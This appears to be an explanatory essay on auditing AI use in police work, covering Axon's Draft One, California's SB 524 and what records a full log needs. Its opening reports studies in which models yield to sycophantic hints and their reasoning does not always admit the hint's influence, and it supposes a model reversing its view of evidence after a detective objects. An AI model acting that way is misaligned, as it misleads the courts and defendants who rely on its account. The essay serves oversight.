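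By this measure, models were most open about sycophantic hints, which here came from a professor. They mentioned the professor in both texts in 58.8% of cases and in neither text in 2.4%. This seems to conflict with the 53.9% from the other analysis, in which sycophantic hints were among the least acknowledged. This is probably because a word search counts any mention of the professor, whereas the other analysis used a language model to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. Young also reports that different ways of classifying the sycophancy cases had agreement as low as κ = 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

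All these experiments predate the strongest models of late 2026, and models differ too much to assume that newer ones explain their answers better. Any model's reasoning can give an auditor a lead, such as a sentence about what the detective wants, but the auditor cannot use it to certify that nothing else influenced the answer.

### What a full log would have to hold

A log of the system's inputs does not depend on the model's explanation of its own behavior. To be useful, it must include everything that could have conveyed the user's expectation and everything an auditor needs to rerun the request.

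| Record | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Every message, including repeated and abandoned requests | Whether the user stated an expectation or kept asking until the answer suited them |
| Hidden instructions, stored memory and all documents supplied | Whether the expectation reached the model by another route |
| Exact model version and settings | Whether a rerun would use the same system |
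| Reasoning text and every draft | How the answer changed after each message |
| Edits, with the editor's name and the time | Whether a statement came from the model or from a person |

Leaving out one of these can make a cued answer look independent. A detective could ask three times, in neutral words, for a summary of the burglary file and keep only the version that was hardest on Reed. A log of the request that produced that version would contain no cue, because the detective's expectation affected which version was kept. Some developers show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, so a police force might need the developer's help to keep the full text.

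### Axon's Draft One

Commercial police software has kept much less than this. Axon's Draft One uses a version of ChatGPT to write police reports from body-camera audio. It leaves placeholders for details the officer should add. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement that they have reviewed it, and copies it into the police records system. Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026) reports that some understaffed departments were using the program in October 2026.

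In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, examined Draft One's manuals and police records. It found that the product saved neither the original draft nor later versions. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft, signed the statement or changed the settings, but not who had written which sentence. If an officer generated several drafts from the same recording, nobody could compare them afterwards. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, could not list the reports written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from a four-month period because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the product's name.

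Axon chose this design because it did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors, one of its managers explained. Another Axon employee compared Draft One to a word processor, arguing that nobody expects officers to save every version of a report they type. The comparison is poor because a word processor does not generate statements of fact. If a report states that a suspect made a threatening gesture, a court needs to know whether the officer saw it or the program inferred it from the audio. Laperruque wrote in August 2026 that the product was still designed to avoid tracking officers' edits.

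Some information about edits can evidently be kept, because Axon (2025) describes a process that summarises the edits, removes personal details and keeps the resulting insights indefinitely. These insights may help the company improve its product, but they would not let a defendant reconstruct a particular report. Axon also says it is building a way for Draft One to learn each agency's preferred style. A log would then have to record which learned rules applied to a given report, since an agency's preferences could affect how the program describes an encounter.

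### California's SB 524

California now requires some of the missing records. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 524 on 10 October 2025, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 524*, a police report written wholly or partly with AI must include the program's name and a statement that AI was used. The officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the program and which footage the program processed. Utah and other states have also been passing laws on such reports, according to EFF.

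A judge or defence lawyer can compare the first draft with the final report to see what changed. If the threatening gesture appears only in the final report, it was added after the program wrote the first draft. In 2025, EFF found that these first drafts were disappearing from Draft One, and California agencies must now keep them.

The law does not require a log of edits, so the two versions may not show who made a change or when. An earlier version of the bill (California Legislature, 2025) would have required the program to keep every change and identify the person who made it. The final law also does not require agencies to keep the officer's instructions, the exact model version or the program's learned preferences. Keeping only the "first draft" also leaves doubt when an officer generates several drafts and uses the last.

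SB 524 is also narrow in scope, covering only programs that draft report narratives from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. It does not seem to cover a detective who asks a chatbot to summarise a case file and list the evidence against Reed, though the detective's wording could influence that answer more directly.

### What only a rerun can show

A complete log can more easily show that an answer was not cued than that it was. If nothing the model received revealed what the detective expected, and the detective asked only once, that expectation cannot have affected the answer. Video of a dog's search cannot rule out cueing in this way, because the handler's signal may be too small to see.

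If the log does contain a cue, it shows only that the cue could have had an effect. Suppose the model first called the evidence against Reed weak, the detective objected, and the model then called it strong. The order of events suggests that the objection changed the answer, but the model might have corrected a real mistake or changed its answer by chance. Only repeated runs with and without the objection, like those in the burglary example, can show how often the answer would have changed anyway.

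With Draft One, the cue may be in the recording. The program processes the audio but not the video, so an officer who shouts "stop resisting" supplies an interpretation of the struggle that the program cannot check. An auditor could compare drafts generated from the transcript with and without those words. Some difference would be proper, because the report should include the shout. The auditor should look for drafts that state as fact that the suspect resisted.
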